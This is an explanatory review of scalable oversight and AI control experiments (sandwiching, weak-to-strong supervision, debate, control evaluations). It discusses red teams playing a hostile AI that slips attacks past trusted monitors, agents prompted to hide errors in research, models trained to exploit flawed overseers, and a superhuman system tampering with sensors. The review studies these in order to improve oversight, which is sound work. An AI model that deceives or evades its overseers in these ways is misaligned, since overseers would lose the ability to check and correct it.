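# Execution and judgment in scalable oversight and AI control experiments

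## The experiments and the two kinds of work in them

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Researchers in the related field of AI control assume that an AI system may be working against its developers, and test whether the safeguards around it would still hold. Four types of experiment recur in the two fields: sandwiching, weak-to-strong supervision, debate and control evaluations.

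The oversight problem arises from how developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no rater could reliably judge for safety or for whether it does what the user wanted. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes a widening gap between the difficulty of the tasks AI systems take on and the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask for supervision (labels, rewards or critiques)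 that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

### Why a direct test is out of reach

The direct test of scalable oversight would have people supervise a system that outperforms every human at some task, then see whether it does the task well. When Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022, no system broadly exceeded human abilities, so the test could not be run. Better models remove that obstacle, but a harder one remains. Someone has to know what good work looks like to tell whether the supervision worked, and nobody knows that for a task beyond every human evaluator.

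Leike says a test task should be real, too hard for people to evaluate without help, and accompanied by ground truth, meaning a correct answer that the experimenters know. These requirements conflict, because a real task that people cannot evaluate will normally have no known answer. Some mathematics problems are an exception, since a program can compare a final answer with a reference answer however hard the problem is. But as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, developers could then use the correct answers in training and would not need a model as judge.

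Safety is a separate obstacle. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on a patient gives direct feedback but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. The most direct feedback on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would come from deploying a misaligned superintelligence and correcting it after the catastrophe, but nobody can run that experiment and learn from it.

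Researchers therefore use proxy tasks, which are tasks they can score today that stand in for ones they cannot. The experimenters have the correct answers, or another way to grade the work, and withhold this from the overseer, the person or weaker model that supervises.

### Four forms of experiment

Sandwiching tests an oversight technique on a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts, who can judge its work. Bowman and colleagues built the design on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The non-experts understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge that it needs, and the model does not perform reliably by default. The non-experts use the technique to try to get reliable work out of the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts step in only when the non-experts believe they have succeeded.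 They then compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have produced, and grade it. In the standard example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues' own first experiment was simpler, with participants chatting with an unreliable assistant to answer multiple-choice questions whose known answers took the place of experts. The participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

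Weak-to-strong supervision replaces the people with models. Burns and colleagues first train a small model on correct labels, and it becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, with mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels without seeing the correct ones. Last, a copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, to show what it could do under perfect supervision. The measure that compares the three results is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

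PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling score − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor, errors included, would have a PGR of 0. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Once the data exist, the experiment needs no human involvement, so it is quick to repeat.

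Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, has two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one debater is assigned a true statement and the other a false one, and each defends its statement over three turns of at most 100 words. Neither sees what the other is writing in the same round. The judge, a non-expert person or a weaker model, does not know which statement is true and picks one before reading the debate and again afterward. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it before deciding. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges have been less accurate under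 that rule than under debate. Both methods are scored by how often the judge ends up right. Carro and colleagues' human judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while their change with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was well within chance. In another form of debate, used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes its own answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Kenton and colleagues go further and use the judge's verdicts as rewards in training.

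A control evaluation treats the model as an opponent. One group of researchers, the blue team, designs the safeguards, such as a weaker but trusted model that reads the stronger model's output and a small number of human checks. Another group, the red team, plays the hostile AI system and decides how it attacks, usually with full knowledge of the safeguards. The blue team does not know which outputs contain an attack. Scoring has to measure both how often attacks get through and how much legitimate work the safeguards allow, since the blue team could otherwise win by blocking everything. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a similar exercise for research. The red team would prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and the blue team would try to catch them with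 help from other agents.

### Execution and judgment

All of these experiments mix very different kinds of work. Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's 2024 scale, which runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so anyone competent can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of working out what a research paper implies.

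Execution is work whose success someone can check against a fixed criterion. Judgment is a choice for which no agreed criterion exists, so competent experts may differ. Either can be easy or hard. A proof can take decades and still be execution, while recognizing a bus in a photograph is easy for people but strictly a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down the rule. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, because agreement among reviewers on those tasks does not establish that an answer is right.

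Whether a researcher is doing execution or judgment depends on what is already fixed. In a weak-to-strong supervision experiment, the task, models, data, rules and metric make up the setting. Once the setting is fixed, trying to raise the PGR is execution, and the researcher can see from the PGR whether the last change helped. But the researcher can't determine from within the setting whether the PGR has any bearing on people supervising a superhuman system.

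In many fields, a choice that is hard to grade eventually affects something measurable. Griffin's example is a document on company culture, which is hard to grade by itself but might improve profits. He also notes that ideas for making AI more capable can be tested on benchmarks. Alignment may have no such outcome that is safe to wait for. The division between the two kinds of work matters for handing alignment research to AI agents because agents may do well at one while making unnoticed mistakes in the other. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a setting in which agents already raised a fixed score further than human researchers did. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in the choices no score covers could go undetected.

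### The steps of an experiment

An experiment of any of the four forms goes through roughly the same steps, though rarely in so clean an order.

| Step | What the researchers do | Kind of work | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the proxy task | Find a task they can score that resembles supervising a superhuman system | Mostly judgment | Known answers settle the scoring but not the resemblance |
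| Set the capability gap | Decide who oversees whom, and what the overseer lacks | Mostly judgment | Test scores give the size of the gap, not whether it is the right kind of gap |
| Choose the baseline and the metric | Decide what a method has to beat, and on which number | Mostly judgment | No outside standard ranks the candidates |
| Iterate on methods | Change the method, rerun it, keep what raises the score | Mostly execution | The score on data held back from training |
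| Search for attacks | Look for outputs that fool the overseer or get past the safeguards | Mostly execution | Whether the attack succeeds under the rules |
| Interpret the result | Say what the score implies about stronger systems | Mostly judgment | Nothing available today |

The last two columns are a working hypothesis. If it is right, AI agents should do well at iterating on methods and searching for attacks some time before they do well at the rest. Human experts should also disagree more about which proxy task to choose than about whether a given method scored higher on it. The hypothesis could fail if agents turn out to choose tasks and metrics about as well as experienced researchers. It could also fail if iteration takes more judgment than it seems to, because high scores keep coming from quirks of the setting and someone has to keep repairing it.

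The markings for the capability gap and the search for attacks are less certain than the others. The capability gap is partly a matter of measurement. Elasky and colleagues report how often each debater and each judge solves the problems alone. On a set of abstract visual puzzles, the debater scored 62.5% and the judge 12.5% in one pairing, compared with 60.5% and 28.8% in another. Producing those figures is execution, but deciding which pairing looks more like a person facing a superhuman system is judgment, and it is hard to see how further measurement would settle it. The search for attacks counts as execution only after someone has specified the attacker's knowledge, goals and access. Under different assumptions, a set of safeguards that held may fail, or the reverse.

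In every row, even steps that look well defined contain many small judgment calls. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI agent searches for bad behavior in another model. The agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build an environment that might provoke them, how to read each transcript and how to present what it found. Many of these calls probably don't affect the results, but some do. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, debate raised the judge's classification score over consultancy by 14.0 points with their main prompt and by 7.3 points with a simpler one. A researcher might settle the wording of a prompt in an afternoon, but here it was associated with a twofold difference in the size of the effect, though not in its direction.

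Reading transcripts is harder to define precisely than prompt wording or scores. To find out why debate helped some judges and not others, Elasky and colleagues reviewed what the judges had written. The judges who gained treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify, while those who did not tended to treat it as testimony to summarize. This explanation is plausible and useful, but it depends on distinguishing verifying from summarizing, and two careful readers could disagree about which a judge is doing when it restates an objection, checks half of it and then agrees.

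## Choosing a task that stands in for superhuman supervision

Nobody has the right answers for superhuman work, so a proxy task has to create the overseer's ignorance artificially. Researchers have built such tasks on four kinds of gap: between experts and laypeople, between large and small models, between hard and easy problems, and between research published before and after some date. Each resembles the gap between people and a superhuman system in some ways, and researchers have to judge whether those similarities are the ones that matter.

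### Non-experts checked by experts

The sandwiching design grew out of an observation about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) noted that GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and that the model could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it continued a prompt the way a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less knowledge than a model can get its best output, and how they can tell whether they have.

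Cotra wanted tasks for which no program can compute an adequate score. This excluded the board game Go, where a program can determine the winner and where training on wins alone took AlphaGo Zero past every human player. In one of her examples, people who can't code train a model to write short functions. In another, people who are fluent in English but barely know French train a translator. In each case, researchers first train a version of the model with expert feedback, and the non-experts then try to train one that performs as well. The non-experts can split the problem among many people, ask the model to justify its answers in simpler language, or use other models to explain technical terms.

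The non-experts in a sandwiching experiment may not use anything from the experts. One commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* raised the worry behind this rule, which is that anyone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 could simply train it on a collection of such advice. Another commenter compared the non-experts to a business owner who needs a lawyer to draft a contract. People have worked on that problem for centuries, yet the commenter still expected an owner who knew the law to end up with a much better contract. If the commenter is right, sandwiching is a demanding test, and quick success on it should raise suspicions about the task.

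Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment on this plan with two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, many of which need specialized knowledge that the participants lacked. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. A data-labeling company supplied five participants for each test. Each answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter chat model, and then a different 100 without it.

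| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants represented people overseeing a superhuman system, and the chat model represented the system. Bowman and colleagues loosened Cotra's design by replacing the experts with an answer key and having participants only talk to the model, not retrain it. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much. But it did remove part of the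 problem, because an overseer in the full design has to recognize without feedback when a method has become reliable.

The participants were not good at judging which answers to trust. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants had accepted false claims because the model made the claims sound plausible. A real overseer would need to make this judgment well, even if the average score were high.

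Stand-in tasks differ most from superhuman supervision in what the overseer lacks. A layperson stuck on a physics question lacks something a physicist could teach, and a reader given five minutes lacks only time. People overseeing a superhuman system may lack something that neither teaching nor more time could provide.

### A small model supervising a larger one

In weak-to-strong supervision, the small model stands for the people, the large one stands for the superhuman system, and existing labels serve as the correct answers. Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles and on reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The large models recovered about half of the performance gap on the language tasks, roughly 10% on reward modeling, and close to none on chess with the smallest supervisors. A researcher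 who had tried only one of these tasks would have formed a different view of the problem. Reward modeling is a standard step in training chat assistants, so one of the poor results came from the task closest to actual alignment work.

Burns and colleagues also improved some results by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where those contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term did not help in every setting, and they warn that two features of the setup may make all of these figures too optimistic.

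They call one of these features imitation saliency. A student trained on a supervisor's labels can learn the task, or it can learn to predict what the supervisor would say, mistakes included. Future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and will probably predict human mistakes very well. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models. They did copy some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which suggests that weak models' mistakes are hard for strong models to reproduce. If human mistakes are easier to reproduce, a superhuman student might copy its supervisor far more faithfully.

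In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related danger, that a method picks up whatever stands out most to the model instead of the truth. They gave a model pairs of solutions to school math problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one of the two at random, for example with extra punctuation or with a character in the prompt who agreed with it. Methods for drawing out the model's knowledge did worse on the marked problems, especially when the marks were most conspicuous. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. What a person would say might stand out just as much to a future model, and a method could pick that up instead of the truth. These methods used either no labels or labels from an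 easier task, so the results don't carry over directly to weak-to-strong supervision, but they suggest that a method can look better than it is on a dataset where no other feature stands out as much as the truth.

Theory has not settled how much a supervisor's errors matter. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that the strong model starts with one bias and that the weak labels carry another. They prove that training on a mixture of the two leaves an error that more data cannot remove, and that an error also remains if the strong model revises the labels first. In their test on school math problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak supervisors. Other theorists, starting from different assumptions, have proved that training on weak labels can succeed. The disagreement is mostly about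 how the strong model's existing knowledge relates to the supervisor's errors, and nobody can yet observe that relation for people supervising a superhuman system.

The other feature is pretraining leakage. The large models had probably already read human-level answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones, before weak supervision began. A superhuman system would have no superhuman answers to read, so its knowledge may be harder to draw out. Bowman and colleagues raise the same concern about their own experiment, because multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web. To check for leakage, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a student model that had learned from images without category labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

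Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used the same pairing for image classification but had the supervisor label unfamiliar material. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption that the supervisor had not seen in training, the student did worse than its supervisor. They then trained a student to learn how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors, which helped considerably. Still, the encouraging result with AlexNet seems to depend on a supervisor that is familiar with the kind of material it is labeling, and people overseeing superhuman work would often lack that familiarity.

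A small model may also miss part of what a person brings to the task. Sam Bowman's 2022 post *Artificial sandwiching* proposed having a model play the non-expert. One commenter replied that the interesting part of sandwiching is getting a person's goals into the AI system, as when someone wants a particular kind of essay. Multiple-choice questions leave that out. The commenter suggested giving the small model a hidden goal and checking whether the large model ends up serving it. Another commenter proposed chess, with a weak player learning from a strong adviser that the experimenters have made worse, either by mixing in random moves or by having it recommend subtly losing ones. The experimenters would then know the truth and control how bad the advice is. The commenter conceded that this might reduce the problem to learning from a noisy signal.

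A harder form of sandwiching trains the model to exploit the overseer. The experimenters build one overseer with known flaws and one that is sound. They reward the model for high scores from the flawed overseer and add a bonus for the amount by which those scores exceed the sound overseer's. If the model still does good work under an oversight method, the method has passed a tougher test than one using a model with no incentive to cheat. The experimenters can also raise the bonus until each method fails, then compare methods by how large a bonus they withstand. The experiment needs simulated overseers, because the experimenters have to know the flaws exactly and repeat the training many times. Real people have blind spots that nobody has listed, so a method that covers every simulated flaw could still miss important human ones.

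### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

People can often grade easy problems reliably even when they can't grade hard ones. An easy-to-hard experiment therefore trains a model only on easy problems and tests it on hard ones. The labels on the easy problems stand in for the supervision people can provide, and the model's work on the hard problems stands in for superhuman work. The experimenters check the model's answers to the hard problems against an answer key they hold back.

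The evidence on whether training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones is mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using the results of thousands of language models and a statistical method from educational testing. Neither training on easy questions nor training on hard ones brought consistent gains across the full range of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on planning problems, where difficulty means the number of steps and connections in the plan. When models were trained only on small problems, every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on large ones, although scores still fell as the problems grew.

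A plausible reason for the difference is that a larger planning problem needs more steps of the same procedure, while a harder exam question may need a new one. Superhuman research probably involves both kinds of difficulty. Testing only on problems that grow in size will tend to give more hopeful results.

Researchers have to choose what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues deliberately left human opinion out of their difficulty ranking, which makes it more objective. But for oversight, a hard problem is one that people can't grade, and models don't necessarily get those problems wrong. Many models may fail a long calculation that a person with a calculator can check in a minute. Every hard problem in such an experiment also has an answer that somebody has already worked out.

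Canavan and colleagues point to two more ways in which standard datasets are easier than real work. The datasets usually contain about as many right answers as wrong ones, and every question has an answer. Someone looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, so Canavan and colleagues included training sets in which 99% or all of the command sequences were safe. They also mixed math problems with political value statements, to test whether a method would give confident answers on the math and uncertain ones on the politics. None of the methods they tried, including one trained on simple number comparisons, performed reliably well across these tests.

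### Research that people have already finished

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends. The model makes a research decision from what was known earlier, and an overseer who also hasn't seen the outcome judges that decision. The model stands in for a system whose research people can't yet check, but here the answer can be checked against the later literature. Of all the proxies, this one comes closest to the judgment that alignment research needs, because the questions come from actual research.

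*ForeSci* (2026) is a set of test questions built this way. For each question, it gives the system a collection of papers from before a cutoff date and scores the answer against later papers that the system can't see. The system may have to predict a technical development, find a bottleneck and the opportunity it would open up, rank research directions, or position a project for a particular publication venue. *Proof of Time* (2026) has systems read language-processing papers from 2021 to 2024 and predict later events, such as which papers win awards and how far benchmark records advance.

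A benchmark record is a fairly firm fact, but a paper award reflects a committee's opinion. Later papers show only what researchers chose to pursue, so they omit good ideas that nobody tried. Bowkis and colleagues themselves give examples of whole fields holding on to mistaken ideas, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief in an ether that carried light. A model that correctly disagreed with its field could score badly until the field caught up. This kind of proxy therefore partly tests whether a model can anticipate researchers rather than whether it is right.

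The other weakness is that a model may already have seen the outcome. *ForeSci* turned off web search, but that doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and developers often don't say when their training data ends. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares models' research ideas with published papers, tested four 2026 models but could directly check only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a cutoff of March 2026, because the other three had no stated cutoff. A model that had memorized papers should match those from before its cutoff better. Measured by overlap in citations, Gemini matched the later papers better in all sixteen comparisons. Human papers showed the same pattern, so the difference came from the papers and gave no sign of memorization.

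When a model's training cutoff is unknown, researchers have to argue that it isn't recalling the outcomes it is asked to predict. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asks which of two ideas did better on a benchmark, and its main model, Qwen3, has no documented cutoff. The paper argues that a model could rely on recall only by memorizing the outcomes of a great many pairings across 1,918 leaderboards, since the results are stripped from the text it sees. This makes wholesale memorization unlikely, though it is weaker evidence than a clean split by date. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes, but does not carry out, a stronger design in which researchers record the model, prompts and forecasts before the target papers exist, then score the forecasts under rules fixed in advance. This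 would largely prevent leakage, but the researchers would have to wait for the papers.

### How proxy tasks expire

Sandwiching works only while the model is more capable than the non-experts and less capable than the experts. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one participant on each test scored so well without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the model had little to add. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results and acknowledged that this makes it harder to notice cases where the model fails to help. Leading models have since reached the expert estimate for MMLU, so a participant can now score well by copying such a model's answers, and a high score is no longer evidence that the participant supervised the model.

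Weak-to-strong experiments stay useful for longer, because researchers can always choose a smaller supervisor. But the task can still become too easy for the student. Burns and colleagues found that, on many language tasks, giving their largest models five worked examples in the prompt was about as good as fully training them on correct labels. When a model needs so little help to show what it knows, researchers learn less from the experiment about how to draw out knowledge that is hard to reach. Easy-to-hard experiments need new hard problems as models improve, and each problem needs a known answer.

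Finished research becomes unusable for a different reason. A new model with a later cutoff may have been trained on the answers to every question in the test, however hard the questions are. New papers can replace the old ones, but only as fast as people publish them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which makes many more finished results available. But the experiment then tests models less like the ones that raise the problem.

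Cotra foresaw that models would pass the best humans at some fuzzy tasks and suggested ways to continue. Researchers could give both experts and laypeople the best available tools and see whether the laypeople then match the experts. For a task such as picking stocks, they could compare a model trained on expert feedback with one trained on actual prices over the following year. Cotra thought such outcomes were useful for checking a method but frightening to depend on, since a strongly superhuman system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them. She also argued that if the same tools work for people at many skill levels and in many fields, there is no particular reason to expect them to fail just beyond the best humans. This extrapolation is reasonable for a model slightly better than the best expert, but it gives much less assurance about a model that is far better or that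 reasons in ways no expert does.

### Judging a proxy

The problems with each proxy suggest questions to ask before running an experiment. Researchers can answer some of them with a short pilot study.

| Question | How to check | Measurement or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the overseer fall short without help? | Score the overseer alone | Measurement |
| Could the model do better than the overseer? | Train a copy on correct answers and score it | Measurement |
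| Do simple methods leave room for improvement? | Run them and compare with that copy | Measurement |
| Is the recorded answer right? | Recheck a sample with independent experts | Measurement for exam questions, largely judgment for research |
| Has the model already seen the answers? | Compare results from before and after its cutoff | Measurement if the developer states a cutoff, otherwise judgment |
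| Does anything stand out to the model more than the truth? | Plant distracting features and see whether scores fall | Measurement for the planted features, judgment about the rest |
| Are the overseer's mistakes like the ones people would make? | Compare them with people's mistakes on the same task | Measurement on today's tasks, judgment about later ones |
| Is the task hard for the same reason that superhuman work would be? | No available test | Judgment |

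With more work, researchers could replace some of the judgments with measurements. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise today's strongest models and comparing the results with those from weak model supervisors. This would directly test whether it matters if the supervisor is a person or a model, at least for tasks a child can attempt.

No pilot study can answer the last question in the table. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well an AI agent's performance on a training task carries over to the true task without a way to evaluate the true task. The same applies to tasks for testing oversight. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either a theory of generalization good enough to predict the transfer or a better way to evaluate the true task, and their main candidate for the latter is scalable oversight. That second option is circular when choosing a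 proxy, because researchers would need a working oversight method to validate the task meant to test that method.

Using several proxies helps somewhat, because a method that succeeds with laypeople, with small models and on finished research is less likely to owe its success to a quirk of one of them. But nearly all of these experiments use questions whose answers people had already worked out or later came to accept. If superhuman work produces answers that people haven't worked out and don't come to accept, all of the proxies could mislead in the same direction.

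## Making the overseer weaker than the model

After choosing a task, researchers have to make the overseer worse at it than the model. Debate researchers have done this by hiding from the judge a text that the debaters can read, using a less capable model as the judge, or recruiting judges who don't know the subject. Each method produces a judge who does badly alone, and the experimenters can measure how badly. But debate has helped some of these judges a lot and others not at all, and the size of the gap between judge and debaters does not by itself explain why.

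### Hiding the source text

The first experiments used QuALITY, the short-story reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used for sandwiching. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) put judges at a disadvantage by giving them only 90 seconds with each story. Writers who had read the whole story argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and picked out short excerpts as evidence. The excerpts made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

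Neither side in that experiment responded to the other's arguments, which might have been the problem. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counterarguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges who had only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time, a difference within the noise.

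*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not let judges read the story. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software marked each quotation as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

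Debaters can close this kind of information gap. The judge didn't have the text, but the debaters could quote the relevant passages and prove that the quotes were real. If one debater quoted a sentence misleadingly, the other could quote the sentence after it. A debater might similarly help an overseer who hasn't read a million lines of code by pointing to the ten that matter, though an overseer who couldn't understand those ten lines would need a different kind of help.

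The two sets of experiments don't isolate the effect of hiding the text, because Michael and colleagues also used more practiced debaters and let the exchange run longer. They compared debate with consultancy, while Parrish and colleagues compared it with reading no arguments. Even with the story hidden, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. They suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or at deceiving. In human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the judges' mistakes. In human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence in 52% of them. More skill should therefore make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

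Two papers from 2024 used models as judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues hid the text from the judges and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker model judges, more so when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues conclude from this research that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

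*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in capability. It argues that a sophisticated enough falsehood can fool even a knowledgeable judge. A capability gap is probably closer to the long-term problem, although a superhuman system could easily be both more capable and better informed than its judge.

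### Using a less capable model as judge

Elasky and colleagues withheld only the answer key from the judge, which sees the problem and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles, with correctness determined by hidden tests or a hidden solution. A proposer defends its answer in both formats, and debate adds a critic that is free to agree or disagree. They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognizing right answers with a score for recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

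They tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The table's last column shows how often, when the verdict was correct, the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are their sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own check, consultancy / debate |
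|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

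The three successful pairings gained about 7 to 16 points, counting the smaller gain that Qwen3.5-122B showed with the simpler prompt. The other two showed no detectable gain, though the experiment could have missed one smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not predict which pairings gain from debate. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about nine percentage points more problems than their judges, yet debate added 14.0 points in one pairing and 1.4 in the other. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing. This counts against another explanation Elasky and colleagues considered, that debate works because of this advantage in checking.

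Debate helped only when the critic could classify answers more accurately than the judge could from the answer alone, and the judge verified the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was essentially no more accurate than the judge, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. Checking fell most for gpt-oss-20B, which seems to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of doing its own work.

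Where both conditions held, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. The judges improved mainly by adopting the conclusions of a better classifier. The critic's opening statement was enough for this, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Giving the judge a second independent consultant, which uses about as much computation as adding a critic, did not close the gap on the code problems. The main benefit of adding a critic was that judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This matters if the verdicts become rewards, because approving a wrong answer would reward a model for flawed work. But the critics were free to give their real assessment, and their own errors were mostly failures to notice a wrong answer, so a critic trained to mislead the judge would be a harder test.

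The clearest evidence that the choice of judge can decide whether debate appears to outperform consultancy comes from a rerun by Elasky and colleagues. They kept every answer and speech from the Qwen3.5-122B debates and consultancies and replaced only the 35B judge with the 122B model. Macro-F1 rose from 69.2 to 80.5 with consultancy but only from 83.3 to 83.7 with debate, so the advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer distinguishable from zero.

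Elasky and colleagues are cautious about their two-part condition because it rests on five pairings. Both parts held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from these data whether either part would be enough by itself. Task difficulty could also be part of the explanation, since both puzzle pairings gained and the puzzles were much harder for the judges than the code was. I would treat the condition as a good hypothesis to test on new pairings that combine careful judges with poor critics, and careless judges with good critics.

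A wrong answer key can also distort the result. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests after reading a debate, compared with 30% after seeing only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the tests. For example, one task described a ten-day range that included both the first and last day, but its test accepted only nine. Both debaters answered ten and the judge agreed, so all three were marked wrong. An automated review found flaws in 646 of the tasks. Without that review, debate would have appeared to make judges much worse.

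### Recruiting people who don't know the subject

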